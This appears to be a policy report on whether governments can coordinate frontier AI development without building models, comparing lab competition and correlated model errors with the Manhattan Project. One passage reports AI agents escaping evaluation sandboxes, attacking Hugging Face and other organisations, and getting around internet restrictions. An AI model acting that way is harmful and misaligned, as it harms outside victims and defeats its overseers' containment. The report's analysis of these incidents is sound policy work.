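# Can governments coordinate frontier AI development without building the systems themselves?

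## What it means to coordinate without building

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, usually called labs, train nearly all of them. A government that thinks these systems matter to its economy or security can leave the training to the labs and influence them from outside by paying them, testing their models, setting rules and bringing rivals together for talks. Or it can run its own training programme and, in the most far-reaching version, merge every domestic lab into it. Advocates of outside coordination think a state can get the safety and public benefit it wants without owning the systems. Advocates of a national programme answer that rival labs waste resources on the same problems, and that none of them can stop alone without losing ground to the others.

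Training starts with pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, code and images. Later stages turn the result into a usable product. The work takes data, engineers, a great deal of money, and data centres full of specialised chips, which supply the computing power that the industry calls compute. The research organisation Epoch AI puts Anthropic's costs for 2025 at $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for running models for customers and $2.9 billion for staff, against revenue of $4.5 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026; in the whole of 2023 it had spent $433 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* counts five labs at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and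 SpaceXAI. Universities and public institutes have mostly stopped competing, and industry now produces over 90% of notable models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. On those proportions, a government that budgeted only for the final run would cover about a tenth of the research compute cost.

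### A ladder of state involvement

A government can take seven positions between doing nothing and running the country's only frontier AI project. They can be ranked by how much the state decides.

1. Leaving the field alone. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no federal rule on frontier models obliged the company to tell the US government beforehand.
2. Funding and purchasing. The IndiaAI Mission gives domestic developers public money and access to compute. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, mentions reports that New Delhi could take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return.
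3. Testing and standards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, evaluates frontier models with the voluntary cooperation of labs, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes.
4. Conditions on release. In June 2026 Washington temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, a step that, in the account of Tsiphorah Fried for the Hudson Institute, shocked Europe.
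5. Direction of private labs. In February 2026 the US Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president put government orders first in a company's queue, to make Anthropic change its terms of service. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, points out that it remains unclear how the act could have applied.
6. A public model beside private ones. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained an open model, Apertus, on a public machine and released it in September 2025. It did not compete with the leading private systems, so it illustrates the arrangement and says little about the frontier.
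7. A single national project. Neither the United States nor China has tried this with AI. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

A government can exercise several levels of control at once, and it has many ways to move between them. It can post permanent inspectors inside a lab, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants. It can require approval before a large training run, ration compute, demand security clearances for key researchers or classify their findings. It can also buy a minority stake, hold a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions, or take a majority stake, as the US government did with General Motors in 2009.

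Soft nationalisation is the gradual growth of state control over private labs through contracts, rules, stakes and orders, while ownership stays in private hands. The Cairo Review expects the American version to come in stages. The government would begin with visibility, requiring reports, model evaluations and disclosure of large compute clusters. Next would come conditional permission, which would give officials a say over training runs and risky deployments, and then operational integration, with classified development streams and priority access to chips and power. Outright seizure would become a serious option only if the government found these measures inadequate, or after a crisis.

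Kalash counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government purchasing as forms of nationalisation, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. That definition is too broad to be much use. Drug makers need a licence to sell a medicine, but people don't call them nationalised. The term "soft nationalisation" is helpful once the state starts to decide things that an ordinary regulator leaves to the firm, such as which uses a lab must permit. Kalash argues more convincingly that a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator of the same company has a conflict of interest and may investigate it less eagerly. One form of state involvement can also lead to another. According to Fried, Anthropic became in July 2025 the first frontier lab with authorisation to deploy its models on classified US networks. Seven months later, the US government,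 by then a customer, threatened to compel it.

In this comparison, a state counts as building if it decides that a frontier training run will take place and controls the resulting model. Who employs the engineers matters less. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sketches a plan in which a multinational project hires a company to do the development, pays for much larger training runs, and splits the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among the founding members. The governments would be building under this plan, even though a private firm would do the technical work. A government that only subsidizes a lab or buys from it, however much it spends, is not building as long as the lab chooses what to train and keeps the weights. The distinction is therefore between directing private labs and running a public model, though a sufficiently detailed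 order to a lab would blur it.

### What counts as centralisation

Whether a state builds AI systems is a separate question from whether its country's AI development is centralised. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI able to do most intellectual work that people do), takes centralising to mean either merging all existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. One author was more specific in the comments on a forum copy of the note, writing that centralised means "there's just one project doing pre-training".

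In one of Forethought's examples, a single project does all the pre-training and safety testing, and dozens of private companies adapt its models and sell them. Development is centralised under the definition, even though customers see a lively market. In another, five labs train their own models, but each needs a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one. The definition classes this as strict regulation rather than centralisation. A state can also build without centralising, by running a public model alongside private ones. And a country could in principle centralise around a private monopoly, if its government closed every lab but one and left that one in its shareholders' hands.

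A commenter on the forum copy objected that very involved regulation amounts to centralisation, because a central process then decides who may train which models, when and by what methods. The author replied that the term should refer to concentration of power, and that only a sole developer has sole control of an extremely powerful technology. The reply is right about ownership of the technology, but the definition leaves out control over permission. If five labs with their own expertise all need approval from one licensing office, and that office approves only methods it already understands, the labs may end up much alike. The comparison of cases therefore has to track who decides what training is allowed, as well as who does the training.

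### Coordination without a plan

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gave the classic explanation of how independent labs could coordinate without anyone directing them, though he was writing about academic research. He imagines a group of helpers who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces into separate piles fails because few pieces in any one pile fit together. If every helper gets a complete copy of the puzzle, the team will hardly beat its best member. The helpers succeed by working on the same puzzle together, so that each time somebody fits a piece, the others see it and look for the next step it opens up. Nobody plans the whole, and a supervisor who dictated every move would limit the group to what one person can manage.

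Polanyi calls this "co-ordination by mutual adjustment of independent initiatives", and he regards the market as a special case of it. Scientists adjust to one another's published results much as buyers and sellers adjust to prices. They also need a way to tell which results deserve attention, though no one understands more than a small part of science. Polanyi's answer is that each scientist can judge the fields next to their own, and their neighbours can judge the fields next to theirs, so a chain of overlapping judgements carries common standards from astronomy to medicine.

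Polanyi's evidence against central direction is too weak to support his confidence. His main example is from 1945–46, when the Royal Society's committees listed neglected subjects to help balance British research. Polanyi sat on one of the committees and found its list vague and trivial, and the universities took almost no notice. He treats this as proof that a central authority cannot effectively improve on the spontaneous growth of science. But the committees could only make suggestions, because they had no budget and no power to instruct anyone, so the example doesn't test what an authority with those powers could do.

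Polanyi also explicitly excludes the work of industrial and government laboratories, and one of his own stories shows why that matters here. On a BBC programme in January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could name a technical use for the theory of relativity. The atomic bomb followed months later. Polanyi tells the story to show that nobody can steer basic research towards its eventual uses, but a centrally directed project was already building the bomb when the two men spoke. His argument therefore applies to frontier AI to the extent that developers are still searching for unknown methods, and much less to the extent that they are engineering a known design. In 2024, about nine-tenths of OpenAI's spending on research compute went to something other than final training runs, which suggests that plenty of searching remained.

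Self-organisation of this kind requires visible results, independent judgement and shared standards. Secrecy most damages the visibility of results. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from the Stanford index that 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all stopped disclosing how much data their latest models used and how long training took. Failed experiments are presumably even harder to see from outside, so rivals may spend money repeating them. In Polanyi's terms, the labs have drifted towards each helper working on a private copy of the puzzle. The drift is incomplete because a released model still shows competitors what is possible, and Epoch AI notes that a follower who learns what worked at the frontier could replicate it for a fraction of the original cost.

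Independent judgement holds up better, since each lab backs its own methods with its own money, although labs that seek the same investors and customers may end up making the same bets. Shared standards are under more strain, because a lab that reports its own test scores also has a product to sell. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, would moderate Polanyi's main conclusions but thinks his warnings about economic influence on science should be taken seriously, and they seem apt here. Prices do not solve this problem, because they reflect what customers will pay and very little of the risk to people who are not customers. A government that wants to coordinate without building can try to repair these conditions, for instance by testing every lab's models in the same way and publishing the results.

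Separate organisations will not necessarily adjust to one another. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, studied international institutions, not companies, and advised watching the fragmented field of AI governance to see whether it is "self-organising or simply inadequate". Trade is their example of slow success, since scattered treaties took decades to coalesce into the World Trade Organization. Their climate example went worse. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment. Cihon and colleagues suggest judging a fragmented system by whether the institutions' rules contradict one another, whether the institutions try to complement each other's work, and whether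 anyone moves to fill the gaps. The same checks apply quite well to AI labs.

### Four tests

The cases in the following sections differ in century, country and technology, so this report compares them on the same four tests. Doing better on one test often means doing worse on another.

Duplication occurs when several teams spend money, compute or talent to get the same result. For example, two labs might run the same failed experiment because neither publishes its failures. Merging the labs would avoid the second attempt. But the reason to have two labs is that each can run experiments the other's management doesn't believe in, and a merger would end those experiments.

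Diversity is how much the teams' approaches differ, and so how independent their failures are. It tends to slow agreement. Cihon and colleagues cite the world trade talks. Nineteen countries took 8 months in 1947 to agree a 26% cut in tariffs, while the 125 parties to the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. The later talks also covered much more than tariffs, so the number of parties alone does not explain the delay.

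Speed of consensus is how quickly those who must act together agree on a technical method, a safety rule or a halt. A single national project could adopt a new safety method by issuing one instruction. If the method had a hidden flaw, every frontier system in the country would share it, and there would be no differently trained model to compare them against.

A system is resilient if it keeps working after a failure, a theft, a wrong technical bet or an abuse of power in one part. This usually requires some duplication, because a second lab that could take over from the first spends most of its time doing similar work at full price. The extra spending protects only against failures that the labs do not share. According to Stanford HAI, almost all AI computing power comes from chips made in one foundry in Taiwan, so a long stoppage there would delay all the leading labs at once. Duplication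 can even increase the risk of theft, because every additional lab with a frontier model is another place from which someone could copy the weights.

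## How the private AI industry organises itself

No authority told the American labs of 2024 to 2026 what to research, so they came close to Polanyi's picture of people working side by side without a supervisor. A national programme would have to do better than these labs did.

Private AI companies work with sums that few governments could match. After their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend a combined $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Part of that money builds data centres for ordinary cloud customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, put the research portfolio that Congress manages at $200 billion, which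 covers medicine, defence and space as well as AI. The four companies plan to spend more than three times as much.

Investment has not given any company a lasting lead. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each model. GPT-4 led it for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the top place after GPT-4, up to June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest run was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. These figures need some care, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, however small, and it tracks models, not companies. When o1 took the lead in December 2024, it displaced OpenAI's own o1-mini, so on Epoch AI's dates the company stayed in front for 194 days, which is still only a little over half as long as GPT-4's run.

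### How methods spread

Labs learn from each other through publications and open-weight models, staff who change employer, customers, and public tests. Reasoning models are the clearest example. Labs train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens the lines of reasoning that ended in correct answers. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. Four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on a machine-learning test and describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model. By the same comparison, open-weight developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

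Labs can also copy a method before anyone publishes it. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho explains that once one lab shows that something works, others know it is worth the effort and rebuild it from scraps of public information. Anthropic reportedly reproduced the reasoning method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Ho has only heard this by word of mouth, but it doesn't strike him as crazy. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, most of that delay went into building a product rather than working out the idea.

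Knowledge that spreads through staff moves is harder to date, because nobody publishes what a new recruit knows. Meta is a rough example. In the summer of 2025 it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which released a model called Muse Spark in April 2026. The model's score on Epoch AI's index almost exactly matched that of GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Meta had fallen behind, but about nine months after its hiring spree it was within a few months of the leaders. It also had an enormous amount of compute, so an outsider can't tell how much the hiring contributed. Ho points out that researchers move in both directions between large and small labs, so the small ones don't necessarily gain.

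AI companies also learn what to build from what their competitors' customers choose. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets a model edit and run software from a programmer's command line. It became popular with programmers, and OpenAI released a similar tool seven weeks later, followed by Google in June. Neither competitor needed leaked technical details to see the opportunity, because the product was on sale and its popularity was obvious.

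Selling a model also lets rivals train on its answers, a practice the industry loosely calls distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese lab MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to do this. Ho thinks distillation could reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, but he doubts that this makes up for the roughly tenfold disadvantage the smaller Chinese labs face. They still have to run their own reinforcement learning, and a new training run can take three months, while the leading lab keeps improving its own models.

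Public tests, or benchmarks, let AI developers follow each other's progress, like the people in Polanyi's analogy who assemble a jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. One benchmark, SWE-bench, asks a model to fix real bugs in software projects. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced that its agent Devin could resolve nearly 14% of a sample of them, far above earlier results. Three weeks later a group at Princeton released an open system that resolved about 12%. Other developers could see from Cognition's published score which approach to pursue, and could use the same test to check whether they had caught up.

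Together, these channels keep the trailing group close. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch counts an open model as caught up once its score is within statistical error of the older closed model's. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. Even six months may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and leading labs do not always release their best systems. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

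Customers have begun to treat open models as substitutes for closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue. The industry therefore converges on profitable methods within weeks or months, without companies meeting to agree on them.

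### What parallel work costs

Any waste from parallel work lies mostly in experiments, which accounted for most of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used the stock-market filings of two Chinese labs to check whether this held elsewhere. Final training runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI.

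If followers can skip experiments that the leaders have already run, they should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but much of it comes from the company's video models. Without them the share falls to about 12%, although Denain and Wu regard that as a lower bound. Z.ai's share doesn't fit at all. Trailing labs may have to repeat the leaders' unpublished failures, or they may be looking for cheaper methods suited to their smaller budgets, which would be new work. The data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't show which explanation is right.

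Nobody publishes how a lab's experiments divide between ideas, so duplication can't be measured directly, but a rough ceiling on its cost can be estimated. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on research compute at about $9 billion. By its median estimates, OpenAI used 28% of the five leading labs' compute at the end of that year. If the other four spent in proportion, the five together spent about $32 billion on research compute, and if nine-tenths of that went on work other than final runs, they spent some $28 billion on exploration. A merger would have saved nothing if none of the experiments overlapped, and about $20 billion if all five labs had explored exactly the same ideas, because the merged lab would have needed to do only OpenAI's share.

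The answer lies somewhere in that range, and published figures do not narrow it. The calculation is also crude, because Google designs its own chips and probably pays less for each unit of compute, and the other labs may split their compute between research and customers differently from OpenAI. Still, $20 billion is large enough to take the argument about waste seriously. Schneier and Sanders, who make that argument, complain of "perpetually dueling training runs" and propose that a public body limit training according to its costs and benefits. That body would need to know in advance which experiments were redundant, which is hard when nobody knows which approach will work.

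A lab's size can narrow the range of ideas it tries. Ho suggests that labs short of compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a frontier lab may prefer proven methods because a failed run costs it many times more. He also thinks most of the important inventions have come from the labs with the most compute, so the case for small risk-takers is mixed. But a merger into one very large lab would remove the people with the strongest incentive to look for methods that use less compute.

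### Many labs, similar mistakes

Researchers can partly test how independently the labs fail by checking whether models from different companies make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often they had picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

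On the 71-model set, each standard deviation of improvement in one model's accuracy added about 5 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while coming from the same company added only about 2. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their remaining mistakes were, even when different companies had built them. If that trend has continued, the leading labs are poorer checks on each other than their number suggests.

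Some of this agreement comes from bad questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in one popular test that all 37 of its models got wrong. Every model chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 of the 37 did on six more. The paper attributes such agreement to faults in the test. Strong models make fewer genuine mistakes, so faulty questions presumably make up a larger share of their supposed errors, which may explain part of the link with accuracy.

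A newer study deals with this problem better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models ten sets of test questions, five times each. They compared each pair's shared wrong answers with the number they would expect given the two models' error rates and the pull of each wrong answer on the other 36 models. A score of 0 means no more agreement than that, and 1 means the most there could be. They also measured how differently two models write, using separate texts. If a compression program can shrink two models' texts much further together than apart, the texts share a lot of structure. (Tieman and Markou remove the part that comes simply from using the same characters equally often.)

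The pairs of models that wrote most alike scored 0.167 on shared errors, about twice the 0.086 scored by the pairs that wrote least alike. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference, so two models could say much the same thing and still fail fairly independently. Current models therefore have some diversity, and a government that wants a second model to check the first could improve its odds of catching errors by choosing one that writes differently. However, the scores probably understate how much the models have in common, because the method treats a wrong answer that nearly every model gives as expected agreement. Weaknesses shared across the whole industry matter most for resilience.

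*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises a study in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Solutions from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five models by majority vote brought less than half of the gain in reliability that five independent programmers would have brought, though that gain is still worth having. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the second result gives any country reason to be cautious about running everything on a single model.

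*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they put probabilities on 568 yes-or-no events whose outcomes were already known. This is the most dramatic figure, but it deserves less weight because, without a human comparison, it is hard to know how much of the correlation is peculiar to AI. Errors of this kind correlate even between people who have never met. For example, two careful forecasters who both give an event a 60% chance will be wrong by the same amount when it doesn't happen.

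The consequences show up when many organisations rely on these models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would turn down, so the difference is not all error. Even so, an applicant whom the models underrate has far fewer second chances than one would expect from the number of employers.

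All of these studies measure answers. A government also needs to know whether labs differ in their research bets and safety methods, but the evidence on that is thinner. The spread of reasoning models suggests that differences in method don't last long once one method succeeds. The channels that keep trailing labs close to the frontier also make the labs more alike.

### Why caution spreads more slowly

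Competition makes it expensive for a lab to delay a release. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the policy writer Dean Ball explains that a lab recovers a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. Delay shortens that period, and a two-week pause would use up more than a quarter of the median lead on Epoch AI's index. Safeguards also cost money while a model is running. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI estimated that monitoring its systems used about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitored, though this varied widely between kinds of work. A rival that monitors less can use that compute for customers or research.

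The journalist Sebastian Mallaby says on *The AI Trilemma*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, that if Google closed its AI work tomorrow, progress would continue the day after. In his view, only governments can slow everyone down, and the American and Chinese governments would have to agree on it.

One careful lab can do more than Mallaby suggests, though he is probably right about the pace of the whole field. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Although no law required it to give defenders a head start, Anthropic let partner organisations use the model to find and repair bugs before any public release, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that by June, 21 notable organisations were disclosing about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in a month, more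 than 3.5 times the record from before Mythos. Some of the increase may have other causes, but the timing is consistent with Glasswing having contributed.

A head start of this kind is temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model for hacking tasks, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI also showed that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and restraint by American labs does not affect how people use it.

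In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during an evaluation of hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests of its own, going back to April. The two companies train different models and employ different security staff, yet their test environments failed in much the same way within a few months of each other, a shared weakness that counting labs would not have revealed.

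OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work, separately and on their own terms. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, while it strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions, and the company stopped a wider range of work on its most capable models. According to FutureSearch, OpenAI resumed its frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October, without live internet access. None of these pauses bound a competitor, but they show that companies sometimes slow down despite commercial pressure, since by Ball's argument neither company had much time to spare.

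Defenders of competition can also point out that, because the industry has many independent companies, an outsider with no reason to keep quiet exposed the fault in the Hugging Face affair. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A good safety record has some commercial value too, because business customers have reasons to avoid a supplier whose agents attack other companies. These incentives work best on harms that a victim can see and trace. They do much less about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, or about risks to people who buy nothing from the lab.

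### The limits of cooperation between rivals

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to cooperate on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This helps meet Polanyi's condition that people see each other's results, at least for the results a lab chooses to share. But the Forum has no power to inspect a member or stop a training run, and neither xAI nor any Chinese lab belonged to it at the time of the agreement.

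Antitrust law limits how much further the members could go by themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between American competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies are unlikely to break it by warning each other about a security hole, but if they agree to delay their next models or cap the size of their training runs, they are agreeing to restrict output, as cartels do. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous construction. A short pause to fix a known danger might have a better chance in court, but a lab's lawyers could not guarantee that it would be legal.

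A government can remove this antitrust obstacle without training any models. In 2015 Congress exempted companies from antitrust liability for sharing information about cyber threats. A similar exemption could let labs agree on a safety test, or on conditions for a halt, under an official's supervision. It would not require any lab to agree, and if it were too broad, the largest labs could use safety as an excuse to keep newcomers out.

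By September 2026, some of the labs were asking for outside help with the pace of development. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that independent evaluators work inside the labs, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. He immediately committed Anthropic to the evaluators, which a company can do by itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed that pacing was needed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

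A sceptic could add that a slowdown everybody observed would protect whichever companies were ahead when it began, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both near the front. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but somebody other than the leading labs would have to decide how long a slowdown should last.

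## The Manhattan Project and the Genesis Mission

If the leading labs can't agree on the pace of AI development, a government could take over the work and set the pace itself. The precedent people usually cite is the wartime Manhattan Project. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. He assigned it to the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of the bomb programme. Unlike the Army, which owned what its contractors built, the department gets its most capable AI from companies that retain ownership of it.

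### Army command, company engineers

In the summer of 1942 the US Army took over atomic research that civilian scientists had been directing. In September it gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Groves answered to a small committee of senior officials under the science administrator Vannevar Bush, and President Roosevelt approved the largest commitments. Congress voted the money knowing very little about its purpose, and only a handful of its leaders got a briefing, in 1944. The project's leaders had so few people to persuade that they could commit hundreds of millions of dollars within weeks.

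The government owned the Manhattan Project's land, plants, uranium and bombs, and controlled its patents. It had never run chemical works on that scale, so the Army hired companies that had. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the engineering firm Kellex designed one of the uranium plants and Union Carbide ran it. The University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos, where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs. Most people on the project worked for a contractor, but the government was still the builder because it decided what to make and kept the product.

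The workforce peaked at nearly 130,000 in the middle of 1944. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $1.9 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's prices. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, 34 months after Groves took command, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki three weeks later. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over at the start of 1947.

### Four routes to bomb material

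A bomb needed either plutonium, which hardly exists in nature, or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. In May 1942 Bush's advisers had five candidate methods for producing these materials, none proven on an industrial scale. Bush's deputy, James Conant, thought all five were about equally promising and feared that Germany was ahead. He warned that if the project dropped some methods early, it might unknowingly choose a slower one. He estimated that pursuing all five would cost perhaps $500 million.

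The project did drop one method that November, the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards. Its prototypes were behind schedule. The project kept another method, a reactor that used heavy water, only as a small backup. Outside reviewers led by the chemical engineer Warren Lewis then favoured gaseous diffusion and saw little use for a large electromagnetic plant. The project's leaders built both anyway, along with the plutonium works. In 1944 they added thermal diffusion, which the Navy had been developing separately. The costs below come from *The New World* (1962), the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson.

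| Route and operator | How it works | Cost to end of 1945 | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation, Oak Ridge (Tennessee Eastman) | Magnets bend a beam of uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply | $478 million | Final enrichment of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb |
| Gaseous diffusion, Oak Ridge (Union Carbide) | Uranium gas seeps through thousands of porous barriers, and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster | $512 million | Partly enriched uranium for the electromagnetic plant; the main American method after the war |
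| Thermal diffusion, Oak Ridge (Fercleve) | A liquid uranium compound sits between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter molecules drift towards the heat | $16 million | Slightly enriched uranium for the other Oak Ridge plants |
| Plutonium production, Hanford (DuPont) | Reactors turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists then extract | $390 million | Material for the July 1945 test and the Nagasaki bomb |

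These four routes took almost three-quarters of the money, while Los Alamos took about 4%. The planners had at first expected each uranium plant to do all the enrichment alone, but by 1945 none could have done it in time, so the plants worked in sequence. The thermal plant raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to just under 0.9%, the diffusion plant had reached about 7% by early summer, and the electromagnetic plant raised it above 80%.

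All three expensive routes went badly wrong. The first big electromagnets short-circuited in late 1943, and Groves had to send the coils back to the manufacturer. Builders started on the gaseous diffusion plant before anyone had a working barrier. Hanford's first large reactor shut down in September 1944 because one of its waste products was absorbing the neutrons it needed. It recovered because DuPont's engineers had left room for extra fuel, which some of the physicists had thought a waste of time. In the summer of 1944, Los Alamos also found that Hanford's plutonium would explode too early in its planned simple bomb design. Oppenheimer moved much of the staff to implosion, a harder design that a small group had been studying since 1943. If implosion had failed too, the uranium plants would still have produced one bomb.

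A centralised programme can therefore keep technical diversity if it pays for duplication. Groves was willing to pay because he thought a year's delay would be much worse than a wasted plant. Much of the equipment soon had no use. The thermal plant closed in September 1945, and most of the electromagnetic plant had stopped enriching uranium by the end of 1946, because gaseous diffusion was cheaper. The economics of parallel paths come up again with Operation Warp Speed.

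The centrifuge is the best evidence against leaving such choices to one manager. It eventually proved so much more efficient that it replaced gaseous diffusion around the world. Dropping it was probably the right way to get a bomb by 1945, but no other American organisation was free to develop it on a large scale. Groves could also measure progress unusually clearly, by weighing the enriched uranium and plutonium that each plant produced. The manager of a national AI project would have to compare research ideas whose value might not be clear for years, and would be more likely to stop the wrong one.

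The Manhattan Project was much better at starting work than at stopping it. Its scientists had joined out of fear of a German bomb, and by the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos for that reason. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition against using the bomb without first offering Japan terms, but Groves's office held it back and President Truman never saw it. One order could in principle halt a single national project, but people with doubts would still need a way to reach whoever could give that order.

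### What secrecy cost

Groves wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Most people at Oak Ridge did not know they were enriching uranium. The physicist Richard Feynman later described how this ignorance nearly caused a disaster. Plant staff were storing uranium solutions in amounts that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told them it was possible, and Los Alamos sent him to explain the danger. Oppenheimer did persuade Groves to let the scientists within Los Alamos discuss the whole problem with each other.

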